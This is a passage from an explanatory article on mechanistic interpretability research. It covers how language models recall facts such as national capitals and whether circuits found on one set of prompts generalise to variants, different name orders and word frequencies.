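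Restoring only what the MLPs had added at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues kept the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, restoring the vectors in the lowest layers had almost no effect, so those vectors seem to matter mainly as input to later MLPs. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

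But a model doesn't necessarily store a fact in the places the fact passes through. Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights of a single MLP so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, which seemed to confirm their account. Peter Hase and colleagues later showed that such edits also work in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact.

### From the country to the last word

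This discrepancy prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how the fact reaches the answer. Because only attention can move information between positions, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen words and measured how much less likely the answer became. They did this over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

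Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject. Geva and colleagues found this order regardless of which one the prompt mentioned first.

To see what the subject's vector contained, researchers converted it into token scores as if it had passed through the last layer. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the high-scoring tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia", "Palace" and "Jakarta". In the later layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

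The subject's vector usually contained the right answer, but the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the cases where attention later extracted it. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction when the vector that attention added to the last position had the final answer as its top token. Attention did this in at least one layer for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, and the MLPs did it for 31%. In about a third of the extractions, an attention head's weights linked the subject to the answer, so the MLPs are not the model's only store of facts.

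The roles of MLPs and attention in recalling facts also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 XL would probably look for Qwen's facts in the wrong components.

### The relation arrives before the country

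Blocking attention shows when information travels, but not when it starts to determine the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the second by patching the vector at the last position. It tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight kinds of prompt, including ones that ask for capitals, languages, past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols.

Agarwal ran two basic tests, with "The capital of France is" as the prompt to be altered. To test the relation, he inserted the vector from "The official language of France is" and checked whether the model now answered "French". To test the country, he inserted the vector from "The capital of Japan is" and checked for "Tokyo". He tried every second layer and recorded the first at which the success rate rose above 40% and stayed above it at the next layer tested.

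| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Country or other item takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The relation test has a flaw. If the inserted vector already contains the answer "French", the model might just output it. Agarwal therefore repeated the test with the vector from "The official language of Japan is". The model would answer "Japanese" if it copied the answer, and "French" if it took only the relation from the vector and applied it to France. At its best layer, each model applied the relation in 79–86% of cases and copied the answer in at most 11%. So in the middle layers, the vector at "is" contains something like "name the language", which the model applies to whatever country the prompt mentions.

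Throughout the early layers, information about the country is available at the country's name rather than at "is". In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the vector at "is" changed it in only about 2%. In late layers the pattern reversed.

The order is more certain than the size of the gap. The order held in all four models for every success threshold from 20% to 50%, but at 50% the gap in Llama-3.2-3B shrank from twelve layers to four. All eight templates also put the relation before the item, so word order could have had an effect, although Geva and colleagues' results with other orders make that unlikely.

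### A linear rule for capitals

None of this says what the model computes when it gets from France's vector to "Paris". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a simple formula is a good approximation. Let $s$ be the vector at the country's last token after some chosen layer, and $o$ the vector at the last position after the final layer, from which the model produces its answer. Then

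$$o \approx W s + b$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every country.

Hernandez and colleagues don't train $W$ and $b$. They calculate them from the model, using eight countries whose capitals it knows. For each country $i$, they measure how much every number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. This gives a matrix $W_i$, the Jacobian. They then average:

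$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i W_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \left(o_i - W_i s_i\right)$$

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this works. Suppose France's vector is $(1, 2)$ and Japan's is $(-2, 1)$, and the model turns them into $o = (5, 0)$ and $o = (0, 5)$. Each capital has a direction: Paris $(1, 0)$, Tokyo $(0, 1)$, Cairo $(-1, 0)$ and Canberra $(0, -1)$. Its logit is the dot product of that direction with $o$, so for France, Paris gets 5 and Tokyo 0. Suppose the Jacobians are

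$$W_{\text{France}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{Japan}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{with the average} \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For France, $W_i s_i$ is $(4, -1)$, which leaves $(5, 0) - (4, -1) = (1, 1)$. For Japan, it is $(1, 4)$, which leaves $(-1, 1)$. The average of these remainders is $b = (0, 1)$.

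Now take Egypt, which played no part in the calculation, and suppose its vector is $(-1, -2)$. The rule gives

$$W s + b = (-3, -1) + (0, 1) = (-3, 0)$$

so Cairo gets a logit of 3, Paris −3 and the other two 0. The rule is not exact. For France it gives $(3, 2)$ instead of $(5, 0)$, though Paris still wins. And for a country the model hardly knows, with the vector $(0.1, 0.1)$, it gives $(0.2, 1)$ and therefore Tokyo, because the vector contains almost nothing for $W$ to work with.

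In real models, the averaged $W$ underestimates how much $o$ changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. They calculated $W$ and $b$ from eight of 24 countries, tested the rule on the rest, and repeated this with 24 different choices of the eight. The rule's top token was the same as GPT-J's in 88% of cases. When they calculated the rule from four differently worded prompts, including "The capital of {} is" and "What is the capital of {}? It is the city of", the figure was between 84% and 87%.

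They also used the rule in reverse to calculate how to change one country's vector so that GPT-J would name another country's capital. This succeeded 99% of the time, which is good evidence that the model uses the information the rule extracts. The score is somewhat inflated because they chose the layer and one other setting for each relation to maximize the success rate of these changes.

Capitals were a favourable case. In 48% of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested, the rule reproduced GPT-J's answers for more than half of the subjects. It reproduced 58% of the answers for countries' currencies but only 6% for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. These figures cover only facts that the model gets right, so the failures are not due to missing knowledge. The researchers suspect that the model cannot represent such large sets of names linearly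 in one layer. They also found linear rules for many relations in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and got almost the same result for capitals, 87.5%.

### One vector for "capital of"

Even more simply, the model might add the same vector for every country. The idea comes from older word-embedding systems, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for something similar in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium.

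Merullo and colleagues gave the model one worked example, France and Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the vector at the last position into token scores. By layer 18, the top token was "Poland". The MLP in layer 19 then added a vector that changed the top token to "Warsaw", and it stayed "Warsaw" through the remaining layers. They saw the same general sequence, first the country and then its capital, in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

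They saved the vector that this MLP had added for Poland and inserted it into the prompt "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which has nothing to do with capitals. The natural continuation is "China", but when the vector replaced the MLP outputs from layer 18 onwards, the top prediction was "Beijing". Since the vector came from a prompt about Poland, most of what identified Beijing must have come from elsewhere in the model.

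Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital from roughly 10th place to 3rd among the possible next tokens. Although the vector came from a country, it also raised the capitals of US states, from about 17th to 4th. So it seems to mean something like "capital of this place" rather than "capital of this country".

However, the right capital became the top token for only 21% of the countries and territories, and for 37% the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues think the model had only weak associations for places its training text rarely mentioned. In GPT-J, the effect on capitals was smaller. They also found no sign of the mechanism for relations in which several subjects can share an answer, such as a country's official language.

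Adding a fixed vector is also a worse approximation than the linear rule. When Hernandez and colleagues added one to the subject's vector without multiplying by $W$, agreement with the model dropped considerably. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers a likely reason. A model's vector for a word also contains spelling, capitalisation and other things unrelated to meaning, and the arithmetic works only in the part that represents meaning. Multiplying by a matrix can remove the other parts, which adding a fixed vector leaves in place.

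### An answer as a sum

In the three-step account, the last position uses the relation to extract the right fact about the country. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that many attention heads in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, use a cruder method. They used prompts such as "Fact: Germany has capital city" and calculated how much each head added to the logit of every possible answer. They also separated each head's contribution into what came from the subject and what came from the relation.

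*Subject heads* attend almost only to the subject, and they promote facts about it whatever the question. One promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". *Relation heads* attend almost only to the relation. After "has capital city", they promote many cities, favoring nearly the same ones for every country. When the researchers replaced the top relation heads' outputs with those from prompts about other subjects, the model did no worse on average. *Mixed heads* do both. The MLPs also promote answers that suit the relation.

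Many of these contributions are too unspecific to find the answer on their own, but they add up to it. With invented numbers for Australia:

| Contribution to the logit | Canberra | Sydney | kangaroo | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading "Australia" | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads reading "capital" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The heads reading "Australia" favour Sydney, and those reading "capital" can't decide between Canberra and London. Only the sum puts Canberra first.

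Rohweder and colleagues found that the linear rule can also be split into two parts. They took 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B can correctly name both cities. They calculated one rule for capitals and another for largest cities, then combined the $b$ of the capital rule with the $Ws$ of the largest-city rule. The capital rule and the combination each gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, while $b$ alone gave none. So $b$ appears to supply "capital" and $Ws$ the country, much like the two rows of the table.

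The separation isn't complete, though. When $Ws$ came from a rule for currencies, only six capitals were right. Chughtai and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the subject has more influence on what relation heads promote in larger models.

### Which mistakes to expect

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. In the three-step account, this could happen if the information about the relation is imprecise when it reaches the last position, so the heads there extract an important city instead of the capital. If the information about the country is lost instead, the model should name another country's capital. The linear rule also leads us to expect mistakes on little-known countries, because their vectors contain less information to read out.

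The additive account makes the most specific prediction, which is that Sydney should be the strongest wrong answer. It is both a fact about Australia and a city, so both groups of heads promote it. In the table, slightly more support for big cities from the heads that attend to "capital" would be enough to put Sydney ahead of Canberra. "Kangaroo" and "London" each get support from only one group. Chughtai and colleagues did find both kinds of wrong answer, facts about the subject and answers that suit the relation, ranked high among the model's possible outputs.

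Models seem to rarely mistake a country's largest city for its capital. Rohweder and colleagues selected their 22 countries from 31 whose capital is not the largest city, leaving out disputed cases. OLMo-3-7B gave the largest city as the capital for only one of the 31, Burundi. Even that answer may be outdated, since Burundi moved its capital from Bujumbura, the largest city, to Gitega in 2019. For eight others, including the Philippines and Malta, the model gave the capital when asked for the largest city. None of the accounts predicts this asymmetry. A plausible explanation is that text about a country mentions its capital so often that the model gives the capital even when asked about size. Each question also followed eight worked examples that made the relation very clear, so prompts without examples might produce more errors.

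The approximations make mistakes that the model doesn't. OLMo-3-7B was right on all 22 countries, but the linear rule missed ten capitals. It repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and gave Geneva for Switzerland. Merullo and colleagues' vector produced Vienna for Armenia. One would expect Paris from adding "capital" to a vector with a strong connection to France. Repeating the country's name looks more like a failure to read out any fact.

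The linear rule got the capital right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. Its score of 87.5% on the original list is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on all the world's countries.

### When the prompt names another capital

All these accounts concern facts that the model has to recall from training. If the prompt contains the answer, the model can copy it instead. When Merullo and colleagues switched off MLPs in the middle and upper layers, models lost much of their ability to recall capitals but did only slightly worse when the answer was in the prompt.

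The two mechanisms can therefore compete. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" and counted how often they answered "Warsaw" or "London". Pavlick (2024) presented the results in a talk, *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*. The more often a country occurred in the training text, the more often the model gave its memorised capital. Models also repeated the false answer more readily when it was an obscure capital such as Palikir than when it was a famous one such as Beijing.

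Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, first for frequently mentioned countries and then, as size increased further, for rarer ones. The study used the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which were not trained to follow instructions, so a current chatbot may well behave differently.

The competition fits the additive account. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick measured whether each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b raised the logit of "London" or "Warsaw". They identified a "memory head" that promoted the memorised answer and an "in-context head" that promoted the one in the prompt. The model gives whichever answer has its logit raised more.

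A fact that loses this competition isn't erased. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then left the sentence unfinished a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. But when the researchers applied the linear rule for the relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject (such as "England"), the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. Someone who reads only the country's vector can therefore recover the fact stored in the model and still wrongly predict the model's answer.

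### Countries that played no part in finding the mechanism

The results on held-out countries are good evidence that the model uses the same mechanism to read out capitals across countries. A rule calculated from eight countries usually works for others. A vector saved from a prompt about Poland can turn China into Beijing, and the request for a language, taken from a prompt about Japan, also works for France. These results would be hard to explain if the model had a separate mechanism for each country.

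When the linear rule gives the right answer for Mongolia, it is less obvious where the information about Ulaanbaatar comes from. The examples of the eight other countries don't contain it. But the Jacobians depend on the model's weights, which were trained on text about Mongolia as well as France, so in principle $W$ could contain facts about countries not used to calculate it. For comparison, Hernandez and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the vectors $s$ and $o$ of eight examples, without using the Jacobians. That rule was less accurate on new subjects.

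Much of the information seems to be in the country's vector already. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the vector as it enters the first layer, agreement with the model was far lower than a few layers later, so the early layers evidently add something that the rule needs. What they add evidently does not depend on the question, because the rule worked about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name.

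Rohweder and colleagues tested this idea across relations. They measured how strongly a subject's vector promotes each possible answer after a neutral prompt of the form "France is known for", without using any information about the relation. The linear rule tended to work better for relations whose answers ranked higher on this measure. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B, the highest of the seven models they tested. The lowest was 0.43, in GPT-J, and the largest model, Qwen3.8 27B, had 0.55. This correlation doesn't prove that the rule uses the same information, but it fits the view that the rule works when the subject's vector already promotes the answer.

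Evidence from larger models is limited. Agarwal patched models with at most 8 billion parameters, and for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, Merullo and colleagues report the sequence of top tokens but no intervention. The closest test on a commercial model is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for other places made the model name those places' capitals.

Even where the read-out is shared, a researcher can't predict "Ulaanbaatar" from $W$ and $b$ alone. The researcher also has to run the model's first few layers on the word "Mongolia" and read the resulting vector.

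## Whether a mechanism found on some prompts holds on others

A linear rule calculated from eight countries usually gives the right capital for the others too. But changing only the country is a mild test, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. The model might use other components when the question is worded differently or when the country comes last in a long list. Researchers have tried changes like these mostly on tasks other than recalling facts, such as adding numbers or copying words. Some conclude that a single task can involve several mechanisms, and others that circuits which look different can do the same thing.

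### What averaging takes for granted

To find the circuit for a task, researchers usually score every connection on each of $n$ prompts and average the scores:

$$\bar{a}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{a}_e(x_i)$$

The connections with the highest average scores across prompts form the circuit. Averaging reduces the noise in single-prompt scores, but it treats every prompt as a measurement of the same mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the procedure doesn't check this assumption and returns one circuit even if it is false.

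Suppose a dataset has 90 prompts about well-known countries and 10 about little-known ones. Connection A scores 1 on the well-known countries and 0 on the rest, B does the opposite, and C scores 0.2 on every prompt. The averages are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. A circuit with room for two connections keeps A and C and drops B, which matters most for the little-known countries. If the dataset had 50 prompts of each kind, A and B would both average 0.5, and the circuit would contain both although no prompt uses both.

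Rai and colleagues produced the second situation on purpose. Half of their prompts were sums, such as "10 + 50 =", and half were *entity binding* prompts, which require the model to track what belongs where, such as "The ring is in box K and the map is in box T. Box K contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured normalised faithfulness on new prompts of each kind. A score of 1 means that the kept connections match the whole model.

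| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on sums | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half sums, half boxes | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit works poorly on the other task. The mixed circuit is no larger, but it does as well on sums as the arithmetic circuit and better on boxes than the box circuit. It shares 55% of its connections with only the box circuit, 15% with only the arithmetic circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. So it looks like two mechanisms with some common parts, rather than a third mechanism that covers both tasks. Someone who saw only its good scores on the two tasks might have concluded that Llama adds numbers and finds objects in the same way.

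The mixed circuit has only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's connections but matches its score on sums. This also suggests that circuits contain many unnecessary connections.

Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the mixture, since the mixed circuit passed such a test. The MIB benchmark makes the test stricter by scoring circuits submitted to its leaderboard on private prompts, which researchers can't have tuned their methods to. This is a good safeguard against circuits that fit only the public examples. But if the private prompts contain the same mixture as the public ones, a circuit that combines several mechanisms can still score well. The average score can also be high even if the circuit fails on a small group of prompts.

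### Variants of the same task

A more realistic problem than accidentally mixing sums and boxes is a dataset that looks uniform to a researcher but that the model doesn't process uniformly. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of four tasks: sums, boxes, indirect object identification (IOI) and completing a repeated sequence of names. Some variants added people or boxes, some changed the wording or order, and some replaced names like "Mary" with labels like "Person X". They tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out the tasks that each model did badly.

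For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts of another variant. If $f_{ij}$ is the score of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f_{jj} - f_{ij}$$

A shortfall counted as a failure if it was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts, which was typically about 0.06. The results for 136 pairs of variants follow.

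| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Sums | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, but the totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. For sums, no circuit fell short by more than 0.03 on another variant, whether the prompt used symbols or words. Replacing names with labels had a much larger effect, and transfer failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on prompts with labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on prompts with names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

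The largest differences came from prompts that listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked about one of them. When the question was about the eighth object, the circuit for that position scored 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the circuit for the first position scored 0.27. (In the paper's text, the first-position circuit falls from 0.93, but the tables give that circuit 0.80 on prompts about the first object.) Most of the fall came at the end of the list, since the same circuit still scored 0.68 on the seventh object. Perhaps the model has a special way of retrieving the most recent object.

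Nothing was lost in the opposite direction, where the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, so the pair counts as transferring one way. Rai and colleagues note that, when transfer is one-way, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but overlap. They therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed both ways as strong evidence of different mechanisms. But three of those seven exceeded the threshold by 0.02 or less in one direction.

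Scores above 1 are a separate problem. In Qwen, a circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two, meaning its preference for the right answer was almost twice as strong as the full model's. Rai and colleagues count this as a success because they check only for scores that are too low. Wu and Barez's NDF, which penalises deviations in both directions, would give the circuit 0.02. Fewer pairs would count as transferring if NDF were used.

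### Sorting the prompts before averaging

If prompts differ in how the model processes them, one remedy is to sort them before averaging. Rai and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Score every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
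4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

The method separated different tasks perfectly without task labels. It was also tested on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. It put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts in a group made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits found from these groups clearly worked for different variants, compared with two pairs when the groups were random.

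For the pairs that transferred in at least one direction, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping. The method depends on scores for single prompts, which Wu and Barez found too rough to select exactly the right connections, so it may miss subtle differences. The researchers also had to tell it how many groups to form within a task, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. This is a serious gap for someone who wants a generalising explanation, because knowing that a model has two ways of finding a capital helps to predict its answer about Mongolia only if one can tell which one it will use.

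### The same heads with different signals

A circuit's components may carry over to new prompts even if they don't work as their discoverers thought. The standard account of IOI in GPT-2 Small is that the model finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, altered the prompts so that the other name was repeated too. An algorithm that looks for the repeated name should fail on these prompts, but the circuit still worked surprisingly well. The model reused all of its components, adding only some input connections.

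Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look at what the components pass to one another. Their method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends from one position to another, which attribution graphs with fixed attention weights leave out. Before normalisation, a head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is

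$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(u_k^\top x_d)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the two positions, and the matrix $\Omega$ contains the head's weights. The right-hand side splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$. The score is high if, for some $k$, $x_d$ has a large component along $u_k$ and $x_s$ has a large component along $v_k$.

Because the residual stream is a sum, each earlier component contributes a share along each direction. Franco and colleagues call such a share a *signal*. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to the position drops below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections. ACC++ then repeats this for the heads that produced them. It traces the whole circuit from a single run of the model, without a corrupted prompt.

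The IOI prompts used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In the snack sentence, for example, the recipient Amy can come first ("Amy and Laura") or second ("Laura and Amy"). The circuits traced in GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups, one for each order, and wording made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that matched the wording.

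In both groups, GPT-2 Small uses head 9 in layer 9 to copy the recipient's name to the output, but the signals that determine where this head attends differ considerably. When the recipient comes second, four other heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses this mark to find it. When the recipient comes first, this cue would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structures. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals based on texts in which each signal was strong. For GPT-2 Small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted such texts reliably better than random ones, so the details are suggestive at best.

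Franco and colleagues found the same pattern across languages in the multilingual model mGPT. Circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components but used partly different signals. This is encouraging for the method, but ACC++ wouldn't completely explain how a model recalls capitals, because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, and early MLPs seem to supply much of what many models know about a country.

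Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, object that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits for one kind of prompt also work on the other. Rai and colleagues did run such a test on name order, though with circuits from EAP-IG. In GPT-2 Small, the recipient-first circuit scored only 0.52 on recipient-second prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85. The recipient-second circuit scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on them. So name order matters, but mostly in one direction. In Qwen, circuits tested on the other name order scored just 0.04 and 0.01 lower than the circuits found on those prompts.

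To test whether a mechanism carries over to other models, rather than other prompts, researchers have to compare what the components do, because they can't move a circuit from GPT-2 to Qwen and run it there. Bayat Makou and colleagues review several such comparisons. The IOI circuit was consistent across sizes of Pythia, and its algorithm stayed stable during training even though the components that carried it out changed. Heads that continue sequences, for example from one number to the next, also appear in several model families. But two models can do the same task well and still differ in which prompts they treat alike. For example, GPT-2 Small is sensitive to name order, while Pythia-160M is sensitive to wording.

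### Different connections for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues suspected that many differences between circuits have no functional meaning. To test this, they used prompts containing five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. They varied how common the words were, which left the task unchanged because copying a rare word requires the same rule as copying a common one.

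They took words from four frequency bands and added a control with a natural mixture. For each of these five conditions, they drew three separate sets of prompts. They then used ACDC to find a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words differed, as they would if the model used specialised mechanisms for each, but circuits for words of the same frequency differed nearly as much. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, it averaged 0.385 within a frequency band and 0.366 between bands.

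To see whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions. They then added the connections found for only one band and measured how much the accuracy rose on each band:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the connections' own band}}$$

In the largest model, the connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The ratio would be near 0 if they helped only on their own band. An equal number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01. In the other models, the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.96. So the connections that seemed to be for rare words helped almost as much with common words. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits'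 performance.

Redundancy is a likely explanation. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC can remove either one but then has to keep the other, and a tiny difference between the prompts can determine which one it keeps. A researcher who compares the resulting circuits then mistakes one mechanism with a redundant connection for two different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*.

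A method that never finds specialised connections would give the same result, so they checked that theirs could find them. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token told the model either to copy from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed that disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLPs in those layers impaired recall but not copying. Transfer efficiency between the two rules was −0.06 in these models. This check makes the result on word frequency much more convincing, although an artificial task with two clearly separate rules is an easy case.

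A smaller experiment on grammar, in which models chose between "is" and "are", also gave transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 between frequency bands. In one of the five models, the mechanism had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band where it was found.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a coarser view, on which circuits that differ in detail may look alike, is misleading. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping *all* the outgoing connections of any component in it, including those the discovery method rejected. For the common core in the largest model, this raised accuracy from about 0.12 to 0.97. Almost any circuit will look complete under such a test, so it can't be used to tell whether two circuits are interchangeable. Makou's team could see this only by keeping exactly the connections the discovery method selected.

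Some of their other evidence is weaker. They swapped the vector at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer then followed the inserted vector in at least 94% of cases, whether or not the bands matched. But that figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in two of those models. By then, the vector may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had reached that answer by different routes.

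Whole circuits also didn't always transfer well. In the largest model, circuits for less frequent words were 92% accurate on more frequent words, but circuits for more frequent words were only 72% accurate on less frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for less frequent words had more connections. Size can't explain the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because all of their circuits within a model had the same number of connections.

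### How to tell the explanations apart

These results conflict less than the papers' titles make it seem. Making a word rarer doesn't change what a model has to do to copy it, but putting the recipient second, or asking about the last of eight objects, may well change which cue leads to the answer. It is quite possible that the differences found when word frequency changes are only apparent, while those found when name order changes are real.

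Researchers could find out by applying Bayat Makou and colleagues' test to Rai and colleagues' variants. They would find several circuits for each name order, each from a separate set of prompts, and keep the connections that recur for one order but not the other. They would then add these connections to the core that both orders share. Suppose the core alone has 40% accuracy on both orders, and adding one order's connections raises accuracy on that order to 90%. If accuracy on the other order rises to 88%, transfer efficiency is 48/50, or 0.96, and the difference between the circuits is unimportant. If it rises only to 45%, transfer efficiency is 5/50, or 0.1, and the connections are specific to one order.

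Removing the same connections from the full model would be a useful second check, because it would show whether the model depends on them when everything else is in place. If removing each order's connections disrupts only that order, that is strong evidence that the model has two mechanisms. If removing them has no effect, the result is less clear, since other components may have taken over.

Neither check would detect the difference that Franco and colleagues describe, in which one connection carries different signals on different prompts. To detect it, researchers would have to swap signals between prompts. They could take the signals that direct the copying head in a prompt where the recipient comes first, insert them into a prompt where the recipient comes second, and see whether the head still attends to the right name. The same experiments would work for "The capital of France is"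 and "Capital of France:".

Frequency in the training text may also matter more for recalling facts than for copying words. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite later work by Merullo and others, who found that linear representations of factual relations form only when the subject and object occur together often enough in training. A model can copy "Ouagadougou" and "Paris" by the same rule but recall the two capitals in different ways.

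### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A circuit is one kind of simplified model. Researchers also simplify a network by reducing its vectors to their most important directions or by replacing parts of it with something easier to read. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that such a simplification can closely match the original network on familiar inputs but diverge from it on unfamiliar ones.

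They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The model had to close each bracket with the right type, which requires finding the last bracket still open. They then simplified the second layer's attention by taking the vectors that determine where the head attends and keeping only the directions in which these varied most on a sample of training sequences.

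The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplification would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. This change didn't depend on the training data, and the simplified model matched the original even on new patterns. But when they nested the brackets more deeply than in training, the original's accuracy fell to about 75%, and the simplified model did slightly better.

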